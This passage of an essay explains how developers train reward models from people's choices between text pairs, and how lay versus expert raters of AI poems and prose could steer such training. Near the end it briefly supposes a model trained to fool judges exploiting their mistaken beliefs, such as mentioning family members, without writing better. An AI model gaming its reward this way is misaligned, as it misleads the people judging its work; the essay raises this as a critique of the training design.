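Developers face the same problem when they train language models on human judgments. After a model has learned to predict text, they commonly show people two of its answers to the same request and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second program, called a reward model, to give every text a score, r. The usual rule for connecting scores with choices is

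P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two texts. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces texts with higher scores. If the request is to add up a column of figures, raters can check the answer. If it is to write a poem or an essay, the score can only reflect what the raters preferred, whether that was an original thought or a regular rhyme.

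The two best-known blind tests used models that were trained differently. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that GPT-3 shows how far a program can get without additions such as human assessments of quality. OpenAI, by contrast, trained ChatGPT partly on people's rankings of its answers. Those rankings may be one reason lay readers liked ChatGPT's poems, but the poetry test can't separate their effect from that of everything else that shaped the model.

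Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment on prose (2025) suggests how much the choice of raters could matter. When judging quality, lay readers chose the prompted models' passages 57% of the time, and trained writers chose them 27% of the time. Under the formula, the AI passages would score about 0.3 points above the human ones based on the lay readers' choices, but about 1.0 point below based on the trained writers'. A model trained on the lay readers' scores would learn to write more like the AI passages, while one trained on the writers' scores would learn to write less like them.

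Mixing the two groups doesn't automatically solve the problem. Each pair in that experiment had 21 judgments by lay readers and three by trained writers. If a developer counted them all equally, the AI's passages would win about 53% of the choices. The writers would need to supply six of the 24 judgments before the human passages won a majority. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so this is only a projection, but it suggests that lay ratings can outweigh a small number of expert ratings in the average.

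Collecting more lay ratings would reduce the noise from readers' disagreements, but it would only give a more precise estimate of what lay readers prefer after one reading. That may be all a developer needs if the goal is pleasant verse for greeting cards, but it doesn't measure whether a poem rewards rereading or a philosophical argument withstands an objection.

A developer could plant flaws in some texts to find out which raters notice the faults that matter for the task, then give those raters' choices more weight. Raters could also score enjoyment and skill separately, since someone may reasonably enjoy a clumsy poem without thinking it well made. For philosophical writing, they would need time to look for missing steps in an argument, and perhaps payment for each real flaw they found.

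Rewarding a model for passing as human would be a poor substitute for rewarding good writing. A model trained to fool judges could exploit the mistaken beliefs that Jakesch and colleagues found, for example by learning to mention family members, without writing any better.

Language models can also rate the texts, which is much cheaper than hiring poets. In Sawicki and colleagues' test (2025), Claude 3 Opus ranked poems much as the editors had, though memorization may partly explain this. In Haverals and Martin's experiment (2025), labels saying who wrote a text swayed models far more than they swayed people. Developers who use a model as a rater should therefore hide the source of every text from it, and test it on poems and arguments with planted flaws before using its scores to develop another model.
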